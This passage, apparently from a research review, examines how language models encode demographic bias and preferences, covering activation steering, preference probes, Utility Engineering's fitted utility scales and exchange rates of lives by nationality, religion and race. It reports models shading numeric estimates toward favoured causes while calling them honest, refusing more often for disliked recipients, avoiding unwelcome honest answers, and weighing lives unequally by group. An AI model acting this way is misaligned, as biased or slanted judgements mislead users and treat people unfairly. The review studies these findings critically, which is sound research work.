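where P picks out the candidate "race" part and P⊥ picks out everything else. It adjusts P until this swap changes the model's decision in the same way as swapping the names in the prompt would. For Gemma, the best version matched the effect of a name swap about 85 percent of the time. It was also large, covering 500 of the 2,048 dimensions.

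To reduce the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of the model's activations that represented each applicant's race with an average over all races. To measure bias, they gave each profile an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name and took the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no). The bias score is the average of these standard deviations over all profiles, multiplied by 100, so it can range from 0 to 50. Gemma's score fell by 57 percent in admissions (from 13.5 to 5.8) and 38 percent in hiring (from 8.6 to 5.3). In LLaMA, the edit reduced bias by 32 percent in admissions but failed in hiring.

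Nguyen and Tan then tested whether editing the race representation they had found in admissions would work elsewhere. It seemed to carry over to hiring, where Gemma's bias score fell from 7.3 to 2.7. However, deleting 500 random dimensions also lowered the score, to 4.0, so finding the right dimensions accounted for only some of the improvement. When they presented the same admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit made Gemma reject almost everybody. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit did no better than replacing all of the model's activations at the edited layer with an average.

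It isn't clear why Karvonen and Marks did so much better than Nguyen and Tan. Their models were several times larger, and they edited every token at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited the last token at one layer. Karvonen and Marks also used one direction for race instead of hundreds, and took it from varied scenarios rather than one task. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time in the same model. If size is the main reason, small models may represent race separately for each kind of prompt, while larger ones use a common representation. In larger models, a bias in one task would then be more likely to appear in others.

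Medical tasks give another reason for caution. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active when hospital notes mentioned that a patient was Black, and strengthening it made the model rate the patient as more likely to become belligerent. Switching it off reduced how much the model over-represented Black patients when it invented cases of cocaine abuse. But this did not reliably reduce bias in more realistic tasks, such as predicting risk from clinical notes.

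### Hidden differences behind equal decisions

Some researchers have looked for bias inside models whose decisions don't differ across demographic groups. If they are right that it exists, a model could pass a bias audit and still hold an attitude it isn't currently acting on, which would support the value account.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, computed a direction for expertise by averaging the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences by beginners. They used the score along this direction at the last token of a person's description as the model's estimate of that person's expertise. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, all small by current standards.

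To find out whether the direction affects decisions, they steered the models while they judged 111 résumés for a computing job. The hiring rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

The direction can change decisions, but the models may not normally rely on it. Without steering, the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than the ones it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller found that steering Llama along directions for adaptability and collaboration also changed its hiring rate, and that most of their directions for good qualities in a worker pointed roughly the same way. Steering along any of them may mostly make a candidate seem better in general.

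They then had the models answer work questions from users who mentioned a demographic fact, such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The expertise scores differed between groups, but with no consistent pattern. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian ones. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and considerably lower scores to White men than to other groups. In general, the differences shrank when the user also mentioned having a relevant job, as expected if the model was using the group to fill in missing information.

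Fuentes and Mueller conclude that race and gender influence the models' internal estimates of expertise even where the outputs look equal. But in the caption to their main results, they report no significant differences by gender or race. In the appendix, they report the same for hiring rates and expertise scores in the hiring task. In Gemma-2-2B, the average expertise scores were 34.94 for Black women, 35.05 for Black men, 34.91 for White women and 35.07 for White men. The clearest unjustified difference was that low-income users got answers in simpler language, a bias visible in the output. The study provides a useful tool, but not good evidence of hidden racial or gender bias.

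It also compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Post-training generally raised the expertise scores but mostly left the order of the groups unchanged, except that Gemma-2-9B's scores for White users dropped. In the models' answers, post-training widened the differences in reading level by age and education, and introduced the difference by income. This resembles what Wang and colleagues found in hiring, where post-training made models respond more strongly to almost everything about a candidate.

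*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) provides stronger evidence for a hidden difference. The two Bank of England researchers gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3 percent of the White-named applications and 27.1 percent of the Black-named ones. However, the average difference between the model's activations for the two versions grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one. The researchers also took 32 approved White-named applications and shifted their middle-layer activations towards those of Black-named applications, which turned nearly all of the approvals into denials. Shifting the activations for Black-named applications in the opposite direction changed far fewer decisions.

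Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a bias that post-training suppressed but did not remove. But flipping nearly all the decisions took a very strong push, 40 times the natural difference between the two versions. That difference is about 1 percent of the size of the activations, and at its natural strength it had almost no effect, as the equal approval rates show. They also tried directions built from pairs of names of the same race, which flipped far fewer decisions. But the differences between same-race names were much smaller to begin with, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push.

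The pattern also reversed in another model, Qwen2.5-14B, where steering was most effective on applications with Black-associated names. If both models had absorbed the same prejudice from similar pretraining text, we would expect the asymmetry to have the same direction in both.

Tripathy and Buckmann then used a second model to search for instructions that didn't mention race but would make Gemma discriminate. One told Gemma to judge applicants' "social credibility" partly by their names, which comes close to asking for discrimination. It produced approval rates of 38 percent for White names and 10 percent for Black names. The two most effective instructions that didn't mention names produced gaps of about 8 and 2 percentage points. Gemma can evidently link Black names with lower creditworthiness when a prompt invites it to, but so could a fair-minded person who knows the stereotypes.

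In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) steered the model only within the range of scores it normally produces. They removed or neutralised the direct signs of race or sex in the prompt, moved the activations from one end of that range to the other, and measured how much the decision changed. In university admissions and medical diagnosis, this method and ordinary tests both showed little bias. In credit scoring, Llama 3.1 treated men and women almost equally in the ordinary test, but steering from female to male raised its prediction of bad credit by 5 points.

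Cyberey and colleagues gave four models an invented criminal case in which the only evidence was something the defendant said. Steering the models' internal representation of race towards Black raised the conviction rate in all four, by 2 to 20 percentage points. When the prompt instead stated the defendant's race, all four convicted Black defendants less often than White ones, by 6 to 15 points. Cyberey and colleagues consider steering the more reliable method, because a race direction built from a second set of texts shifted the results the same way. With that second set, however, the effect for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, fell from 20 points to 5.

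One explanation is that post-training trained the models to be lenient when they see an explicit racial label, and that steering bypasses this training and activates an older association with crime. Another is that the steering direction represents more than race. Its first version came from texts in African American and mainstream White English, which may also differ in formality. On either explanation, it would be misleading to say that these models simply favour or disfavour Black people.

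A measure of bias inside a model would be most convincing if it predicted which models later show visible bias. Karvonen and Marks tried this with models that looked fair under the simple prompt. Those whose yes-or-no answers were influenced more by features related to race or sex seemed to become more biased under the realistic prompt. They tested only a few models, though, and had many choices about how to run the analysis. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent, and they drew no strong conclusion.

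### Why a successful edit fits every account

Suppose an orchestra hires fewer women than it should, then puts up a screen so that the jury can't see who is playing, and hiring evens out. This proves that the jurors were using the players' sex, but not why. The screen would have worked whether they disliked working with women, believed that women play less well, or voted for whoever looked like the previous violinist.

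Editing the race direction removes information about race from the model's processing. This would stop a bias that came from a preference between groups, an inference about ability or a narrow habit learned in post-training, because all three depend on that information. Karvonen and Marks used this general approach to remove a bias in favour of Black candidates, and Nguyen and Tan used it to reduce one against them. The edits are a promising remedy for employers, but their success doesn't show which of the three causes produced the bias.

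A more selective edit could separate some of the possibilities. If a Black name helps because it raises the model's estimate of the candidate's ability, then equalising the two versions along the expertise direction should close the gap, even if the race information is left in place. If the gap remains, the bias must have another cause. Fuentes and Mueller have a direction that would suit this test, but their models had no hiring gap, so the test would need models that do, such as those Karvonen and Marks studied.

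To support the value account, researchers would need to find something like a direction inside the model that represents how much a person matters. People from different groups should score differently on it in hiring, lending and medical triage, and those differences should predict whom the model favours in each task. Equalising the scores should close the gaps in all three. If the surface account is right, no such common direction should exist, and each bias should have a separate mechanism. If the character account is right, the direction might exist, but the groups that score highest should change with the character the model is playing.

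### A direction for preference

The closest work to this concerns tasks rather than people. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3 27B choose repeatedly between two tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and scored each task from these choices. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the score. The weights form a direction in the activations similar to the ones for race and expertise, but derived from the model's own choices instead of researchers' labels for texts.

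The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores for new tasks, and 0.83 for subjects that Gilg and colleagues had left out of the fitting. When they told the model that it adored cheese, tasks about cheese scored higher. Adding the direction to one task in the prompt and subtracting it from the other could move the model's chance of choosing the first task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

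These results make the value account more plausible. At least one model has an internal measure of how much it favours an option, and this measure covers many subjects and can control the model's choices. A model with only a separate habit for each kind of task would not need such a measure.

But the probe's scores depend heavily on which character the model is playing. When the model had no special instructions, the probe scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones. When Gilg and colleagues told the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher. Steering along the same direction controlled the choices of all six characters they tried, and they found no sign of an underlying preference that stayed the same across characters. This is roughly what the character account predicts, since it holds that the model supplies the machinery for having preferences and the character determines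 what they are.

The evidence has limits. The direction also separated true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as approval. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices, but steering along its direction did not control them. Most of the characters also came from prompts. In Qwen, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant gave essentially no information about the preferences of a version that Gilg and colleagues had retrained to be a sadist.

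Nobody has yet used this direction to study demographic bias, but Gemma-3 27B is also one of the models in which Karvonen and Marks found and edited the hiring gap. Researchers could give it pairs of tasks that benefit different people, such as writing a reference for a Black applicant or for an equally qualified White one, and compare the preference scores. If writing the Black applicant's reference scored higher, they could equalise the scores during a hiring decision and see whether the gap closed. They could then repeat the test with decisions about loans and patients, and with the model playing characters who hold different views about race.

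## Whether forced choices fit a single scale of preferences

Gilg and colleagues scored tasks by having a model choose between them repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues had already used this approach for outcomes of almost any kind in *Utility Engineering*. They released the paper in February 2025 and later published it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their study makes the strongest case for the value account, because it offers evidence that a single scale of preferences underlies a model's choices about money, politics, work and human lives. If a demographic bias were part of that scale, it could affect every decision the model bases on it.

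They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to reply with one letter. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they used only 8,965 of them, mostly pairs whose ranking was still unclear from earlier answers.

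### Turning answers into a scale

To turn the answers into a scale, they fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome, meaning its worth to the chooser, as a quantity that varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with a standard deviation σ. The chance of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

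where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is 84 percent and Φ(2) is 98 percent. The chance therefore depends on the difference between the two means, divided by the combined spread.

Suppose the options are $5,000, a kayak and a coffee mug, and the combined spread is 1 for every pair. If a model picks the money over the kayak 84 percent of the time and the kayak over the mug 84 percent of the time, the money must be 1 above the kayak and the kayak 1 above the mug. The money is then 2 above the mug, so the model should pick it over the mug 98 percent of the time if its choices fit a single scale, which can be tested by offering the model that pair.

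Now suppose the model picks the mug over the money 84 percent of the time. Its preferences then form a cycle, and no set of means can reproduce all three majorities. If the spreads are equal, the closest fit gives all three options the same mean and predicts an even split for every pair, so a single scale explains none of the strong preferences the model showed.

### Results that grow with model size

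Mazeika and colleagues fitted a single scale of preferences to the choices of each of 23 models, then used it to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were generally more accurate for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and scores on the MMLU exam. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random.

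GPT-4o was also decisive, giving the winning outcome 90.3 percent of its 20 answers in an average pair. The random model scored 58.7 percent, because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. Circular preferences became rare in the largest models, occurring in fewer than 1 percent of triples, whereas choosing by coin toss would make a quarter of triples circular.

The models were then offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. According to the standard theory of rational choice, a lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise should have the utility

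U(lottery) = p · U(x) + (1 − p) · U(y)

If $100 has a utility of 0.6 and getting nothing has a utility of −0.4, a lottery with an even chance of each should have a utility of 0.1, the average of the two. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities of lotteries from the models' choices and compared them with the probability-weighted averages of the outcomes' utilities. The error was smaller in more capable models (its correlation with exam scores was −0.87). The same trend appeared when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, for example in an upcoming election.

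They also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the activations of three Llama models. The probe did little better than chance in the smallest model, which has a billion parameters, but its accuracy approached that of the fitted scale in the larger ones. This suggests that a large model represents something like the worth of an outcome as it processes the description. It doesn't show that the representation causes the choice. Gilg and colleagues later tested that for tasks by steering.

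More capable models also had more similar scales, even when different companies built them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining text is the main reason. If so, the models could have absorbed a common set of values from that text, or a common picture of what people consider good.

All of these results came from choices between two given options. To test whether the scale also predicts answers to open questions, the researchers asked models questions such as which one painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Smaller models did so much less often.

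### When the order of the options decides

Soon after the study appeared, critics pointed out that some answers depended on the order of the options. When neither outcome was a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, regardless of which outcome had that letter, so those answers don't show a preference between the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that models express indifference by choosing the same letter in both orders, since the question gives them no option for having no preference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, it chose the same option in both orders. They also found that averaging over the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, made the fitted scales more accurate across many models.

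This improvement is weak support for their explanation, because averaging would also help if position were simply a bias strong enough to drown out weak preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, estimate the effect of position separately. In their model, the chance of choosing option A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + α))

where each β is the strength of the preference for an option and α is the pull of the first position. Suppose x is better than y by 1 and α is 3. The model then picks x 98 percent of the time when x comes first, but only 12 percent of the time when it comes second. The average is 55 percent, although with no pull from position it would be 73 percent. Averaging over orders can therefore make a real but modest preference look like indifference.

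Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found large position effects in several of the 20 models they tested. These effects matter a lot in measuring demographic bias, because the demographic differences are usually small. In Rozado's hiring test, the lean towards the first candidate was twice as strong as the lean towards women.

Researchers can also let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. When models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, their remaining preferences matched their forced choices in the scenarios much better, presumably because weak preferences had dropped out. But when they could stay neutral in the scenarios, many answered "depends" or "equal preference" so consistently that the correlation fell to about zero or below. Forcing a choice can therefore produce a ranking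 that does not appear when the model can stay neutral.

### Stronger preferences or less noise

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the trend with size that value systems emerge as models grow. But in the Thurstonian model, only the ratio of the difference in means to the combined spread affects the answers. If one language model's means and spreads are twice as large as another's, the two will answer alike. A small model might have much the same preferences as a large one but be worse at understanding the questions, which would make its answers vary more and fit a scale less well. The trend could therefore mean that larger models express their preferences more reliably, not that they have preferences smaller models lack.

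The probes found little trace of utilities in the smallest model, but that doesn't settle whether its forced choices fit a single scale of preferences. Each probe learned from the model's own fitted scores, so if those scores were mostly noise, the probe would have failed whether or not the model represented any preferences.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate preferences from errors by estimating both at once. The models were told what to prioritise, but their choices implied somewhat different priorities. A fit that let the priorities themselves differ from the instructions predicted new choices better than one that assumed the models were only following the instructions imprecisely. So some of what looks like noise in a model's choices has a pattern, though the study doesn't establish whether that pattern is a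 preference or a fault in the assumed form of the utility.

The distinction matters less to someone who relies on a model's decisions. If a small model and a large one have the same lean, but the large one follows it more consistently, the large one will still discriminate more.

### A consistent ranking is not yet a goal

If a program always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, its choices will never be circular, and a fitted scale will predict them perfectly. In decision theory, any complete, non-circular ranking of a finite set of options can be written as a utility function, whatever produced the ranking, so calling it a utility function implies nothing about motives.

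The lottery results rule out explanations as simple as alphabetical order. They are still compatible with a model that estimates how good an outcome would sound to most people and can do arithmetic with probabilities. A skilled pollster could give equally coherent answers without sharing any of the opinions those answers reflect.

To call a model a utility maximiser, one would want evidence that it chooses actions because they lead to outcomes it ranks highly. Mazeika and colleagues' main evidence of this kind is the set of open questions about paintings and similar subjects. The best models named the top option on their own scale in a little over 60 percent of their answers, but named something else in more than a third. The researchers also acknowledge that some moral views, such as a rule never to do a certain thing whatever the benefit, fit poorly on any such scale.

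Mazeika and colleagues also tested what happens when a model's preferences are changed. They used another model to simulate a citizens' assembly of Americans from varied backgrounds, then retrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of the assembly's choices. On new questions, the retrained model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The share of open-ended questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still used its utilities after retraining. That would favour the value account, since training on single-letter answers would have changed what the model said in free text. But the share might also have fallen so little because the training barely changed the preferences those questions tested.

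*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a more precise version of such retraining for choices involving risk. After an open model was fine-tuned towards a chosen level of risk aversion, its choices closely matched that level. Preferences that training can set this closely are measurable and easy to replace.

### Whose preferences the answers describe

Many of the 500 outcomes are ones a language model could not enjoy, such as a kayak, a horse or a furnished apartment in New York. To rank them, it has to answer on behalf of somebody who could, or use a general idea of what is worth having. A reader who reran part of the study with GPT-4o-mini found that the model valued extra years of healthy life for "you" far more than the same years for "you" described as an AI assistant. It seems to have answered the first version as if "you" were a person.

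The scale might describe a character the model is playing. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as a particular politician, its utilities changed to match. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. This shows that a model can produce a coherent scale when it is only imitating someone.

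The scale appears stable as long as the model keeps its default character. "Utility Engineering" tested this by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the wording and the option labels, and placing the questions after long logs of programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. The default character matters most for most users because it is the one that answers them.

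Other evidence on whether preferences persist across characters is mixed. Gilg and colleagues found no underlying preference in Gemma-3 27B that persisted when the model's character changed. According to Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, however, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that models' value orientations stayed stable across many assigned personas. This matters for hiring, where the prompt often tells a model to act as a recruiter, because a scale measured in the default character may not carry over to that role.

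### From answers to actions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which they show by what they choose when something is at stake. The two often differ, since people tend to report what they intend or what sounds respectable. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models and treats their choices in detailed scenarios as revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that a model told it controls a runaway trolley is still answering a question about an imaginary trolley. By that standard, the forced choices in *Utility Engineering* are stated preferences, which is also what Mazeika and colleagues call them.

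It isn't clear that models take the question as a choice between actions. The reader who reran the study reported that, with the options in one order, GPT-4o-mini usually preferred receiving $30 to a stranger being saved from a terminal illness. It explained that the money would bring a tangible benefit. The reader suspected that the model was comparing two pieces of news and assuming that its answer wouldn't affect the stranger. When the options spelled out that taking the money meant the stranger would die, the model almost always saved the stranger. One of the study's authors replied that GPT-4o-mini had always chosen to save the life when he tried the original question, so the example may not be reliable. But the question is still ambiguous, and rewording it as "Which option do you prefer?" doesn't fix that.

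Several studies from 2026 therefore measured a model's preferences first and then tested whether they affected its behavior on other tasks. Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked five leading models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations. The resulting rankings closely matched those the models gave directly. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on where to donate, and their advice followed their preferences very closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers did nothing to discourage refusals, all five models also refused more often for recipients they liked less.

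Asking which of two charities a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers, so this part of the study required little transfer from one question to the other. Slama and colleagues also asked the models to answer reading-comprehension questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, by less than a percentage point. One did worse for them, and two showed no clear effect. On harder tasks, which involved searching the web or solving security puzzles, preferences made no detectable difference, though the tests were too small to rule out a modest one.

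Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more direct test. They fitted Thurstonian scales to the choices of seven models in four areas, including animals and public policies, and the scales correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the study, the scales also reproduced some of the unequal values that earlier work had found models placing on nationalities. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. One version named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Three AI judges, who could not see the prompts, picked the better of the two texts.

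Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to make sure that the judges could detect a difference. The table gives the share of decided comparisons won by the version named first.

| Versions compared | Share won (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2 | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8 | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2 | 57.1 to 65.7 |
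| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5 | 35.7 to 45.3 |

The models could evidently write better or worse, but they didn't write better when offered outcomes they preferred. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a contest with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the scales don't measure anything like a desire that motivates the models.

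The result for harmful causes complicates this conclusion, because it shows that the stated purpose of a piece of writing can affect its quality. The researchers chose causes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to the type of request. In an online discussion of the study, a reader questioned whether a writing contest can make a life-or-death outcome feel real. Ackerman replied that a more vivid prompt would itself reveal to the model what the experimenter wanted.

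A preference between outcomes also needn't affect effort. A conscientious surgeon operates equally carefully on everyone but might still have a view about which patient should get the only available kidney. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may similarly make them do good work whoever benefits. If so, a model's preferences would be more likely to show up in whom it recommends than in how well it translates.

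Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found effects on answers that a model can easily shift. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most of the models shifted their estimates towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. As Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned, its estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, and along the way it described its estimates as honest.

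In most of their tests, Betley and colleagues inferred models' values from the same behaviour those values were supposed to explain, so the argument is somewhat circular. One test avoided this problem by asking models how much they liked various leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, telling them to choose at random between two activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activities they had rated higher. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This conflicts with Zhou and Ackerman's result and is worth testing on a larger scale.

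Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made the choice itself an action by requiring models to carry out the task they picked. Twenty models chose between questions to answer, between long and short versions of an exercise, and between pieces of professional work. Their preferences were strong. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess and converts a difference d into the probability

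P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 600-point gap, the favoured kind wins about 97 percent of the time. Models avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear, and they kept tedious exercises short. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also note a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences.

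It is debatable whether having to do a task is a real stake for a model, as it would be for a person with other things to do. But the study shows that models' choices can be coherent even when they aren't hypothetical. It tested preferences between kinds of work, so it doesn't show whether models would choose as coherently between people.

Together, these experiments suggest that fitted preferences are most likely to affect a model's behaviour when the model itself makes a choice or judgement that could favour one side, as in screening applicants. A null result for essay quality is therefore little reassurance about hiring. Betley and colleagues name the hiring gap found by Karvonen and Marks as the closest earlier example of the effect they describe.

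### One bias on a coherent scale

A high overall fit is weak evidence about any single comparison. Mazeika and colleagues tested their scales on random pairs, and many random pairs are easy, such as $10 against an asteroid strike. If four fifths of the pairs were this lopsided and the scale predicted all of them correctly, GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 92 percent would mean only 60 percent accuracy on the close ones. Choices between equally qualified people of different races or sexes are usually close, so a scale could fit a model's choices very well overall even if the model had no dependable preference between those people.

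In Rozado's hiring test, models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, which puts her about 0.17 combined spreads above the man on a Thurstonian scale. A pair of outcomes that splits 90 to 10, which is typical of GPT-4o's answers to the questionnaire, is 1.28 combined spreads apart. The underlying preference for women may be larger than 0.17, because the models strongly favoured the candidate listed first and averaging hides part of a weak preference. Even so, it is probably small compared with most of the preferences the questionnaire measures.

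A coherent scale makes it less plausible that a model's answers are unrelated habits. It also gives researchers a ranking to check against the model's other choices, as Slama and colleagues did for charities. To test a demographic bias this way, researchers would have to vary only the group, estimate the effect of each option's position separately, offer a neutral answer, and then look for the same ranking in decisions the model makes as part of its work.

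A stable difference on the scale could still come from a model's beliefs about the groups. The model might rank help for one group higher because it believes that group has greater need or that the help would do more good there. As with hiring decisions, a fitted utility does not separate such beliefs from a preference between the groups themselves.

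## Estimates of how models weigh lives by race, sex and nationality

Mazeika and colleagues also used their fitted scales to estimate how language models weigh human lives. By their estimate, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan. They calculated this ratio from many forced choices, and the calculation can produce a large number even when a model leans only slightly towards one country. GPT-4o never stated such a ratio, and they note that it may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

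### How a scale becomes an exchange rate

Each option in this test described a number of people from one country who are saved from a terminal illness. Mazeika and colleagues varied the country and the number, and fitted a mean utility to each option with the Thurstonian model. They then drew a curve through the utilities for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the number of people and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant b_X is the utility of saving one person from that country, since ln(1) is 0. The slope a_X measures how fast utility rises with N. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 people to 20 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200. The curves often fitted very well, and the researchers left out any group whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05.

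An exchange rate is the number of people from country B that the scale treats as equal to one person from country A. If the two curves have the same slope a, the rate is the N for which b_A = a · ln(N) + b_B, which gives

N = e^((b_A − b_B) / a)

If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the starting number of people. The researchers combined comparisons in both directions to get a single figure.

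Dividing by a can turn small differences into large ratios. For example, two models could both put the utility of saving one person from A 0.2 above that of saving one person from B, with a combined spread of 1 for every pair of options, and differ only in how much they respond to the number of people saved.

| | Steep slope (a = 1) | Flat slope (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing one person from A over one from B | 58% | 58% |
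| Chance of choosing 100 people over 10 from the same country | 99% | 59% |
| People from B equal to one person from A | 1.2 | 7.4 |

Both models favour A equally often when the numbers are equal. The model with the flat slope has an exchange rate six times as high because the number of survivors has little effect on its choices. A rate of ten, like the one between Japan and the United States, means that changing the country shifts the utility as much as multiplying the number of people by ten. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the model has a strong preference between countries or a weak one combined with little sensitivity to numbers.

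A flat slope also magnifies errors. With a slope of 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the constants multiplies or divides the rate by 2.7. The reader who reran part of the study noticed that the fitted scale sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, though the model almost certainly doesn't prefer the smaller amount. The study's first author replied that a few swaps between neighbouring amounts are normal in noisy data, and that the amounts often fell into the right order when his team compared every possible pair. He said their usual method, which compares fewer pairs, gave similar utilities, and he recalled a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97. That is good enough for ranking outcomes as different as a mug and an apartment, but less reassuring for a ratio that depends on small differences.

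The same reader wondered what the exchange rate would be for an option's position in the prompt, and guessed that it would be "worth" a great many lives. Under the formula, if coming first adds 0.5 to an option's utility and the slope is 0.1, then coming first is equivalent to multiplying the number of people saved by e^5, or about 148. This would not mean that the model values the letter A above human life. Averaging over both orders should keep this effect out of the published rates, but the example is a reason to be careful about reading such ratios literally.

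Some of the published exchange rates are also extrapolated from the models' answers. Mazeika and colleagues compared named individuals in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in good health as one and a year in poor health as less. Their plot of GPT-4o's utilities covers amounts from about a tenth of a year to ten years, a hundredfold range, but the scale on their chart of exchange rates runs from 0.00001 to 1,000. Any ratio above 100 depends on extending the curves past the amounts in the data.

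### Nationality and religion in GPT-4o

GPT-4o ranked the lives of people from eleven countries in this order, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It valued lives from Nigeria roughly twenty times as much as lives from the United States. For religion, the order was Muslims, atheists, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and Christians, with about ten Christian lives equal to one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues describe these results as "deeply ingrained biases" that appear only when one analyses many choices together.

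The ranking follows the countries' income per head almost exactly, from poorest to richest, so it is unlikely to be random. This pattern suggests that GPT-4o may be responding to need, like people who would rather send help to Nigeria than to the United States but don't think an American's life matters less. The prompt gave no reason to think that one rescue did more good than another, but a model that has learned to associate poor countries with deserving causes might favour them anyway.

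Need explains the religious ranking less well, since it gives no obvious reason to put atheists and Jews above Hindus, or Buddhists above Christians. A model could have picked up that order from how people write about each religion. Training could also have made it especially careful about groups that often face prejudice in Western countries, though that wouldn't obviously put atheists near the top either.

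### Race, sex and immigration status in newer models

In October 2025 a blogger used a similar method to compare lives by race, sex and immigration status in about a dozen newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 weighed one Black life the same as eight White lives, and one South Asian life the same as eighteen White lives. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were about twelve and seventeen. GPT-5 weighed lives from all the non-White groups almost equally, but gave White lives a twentieth of that weight. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 were nearly the same as for GPT-5.

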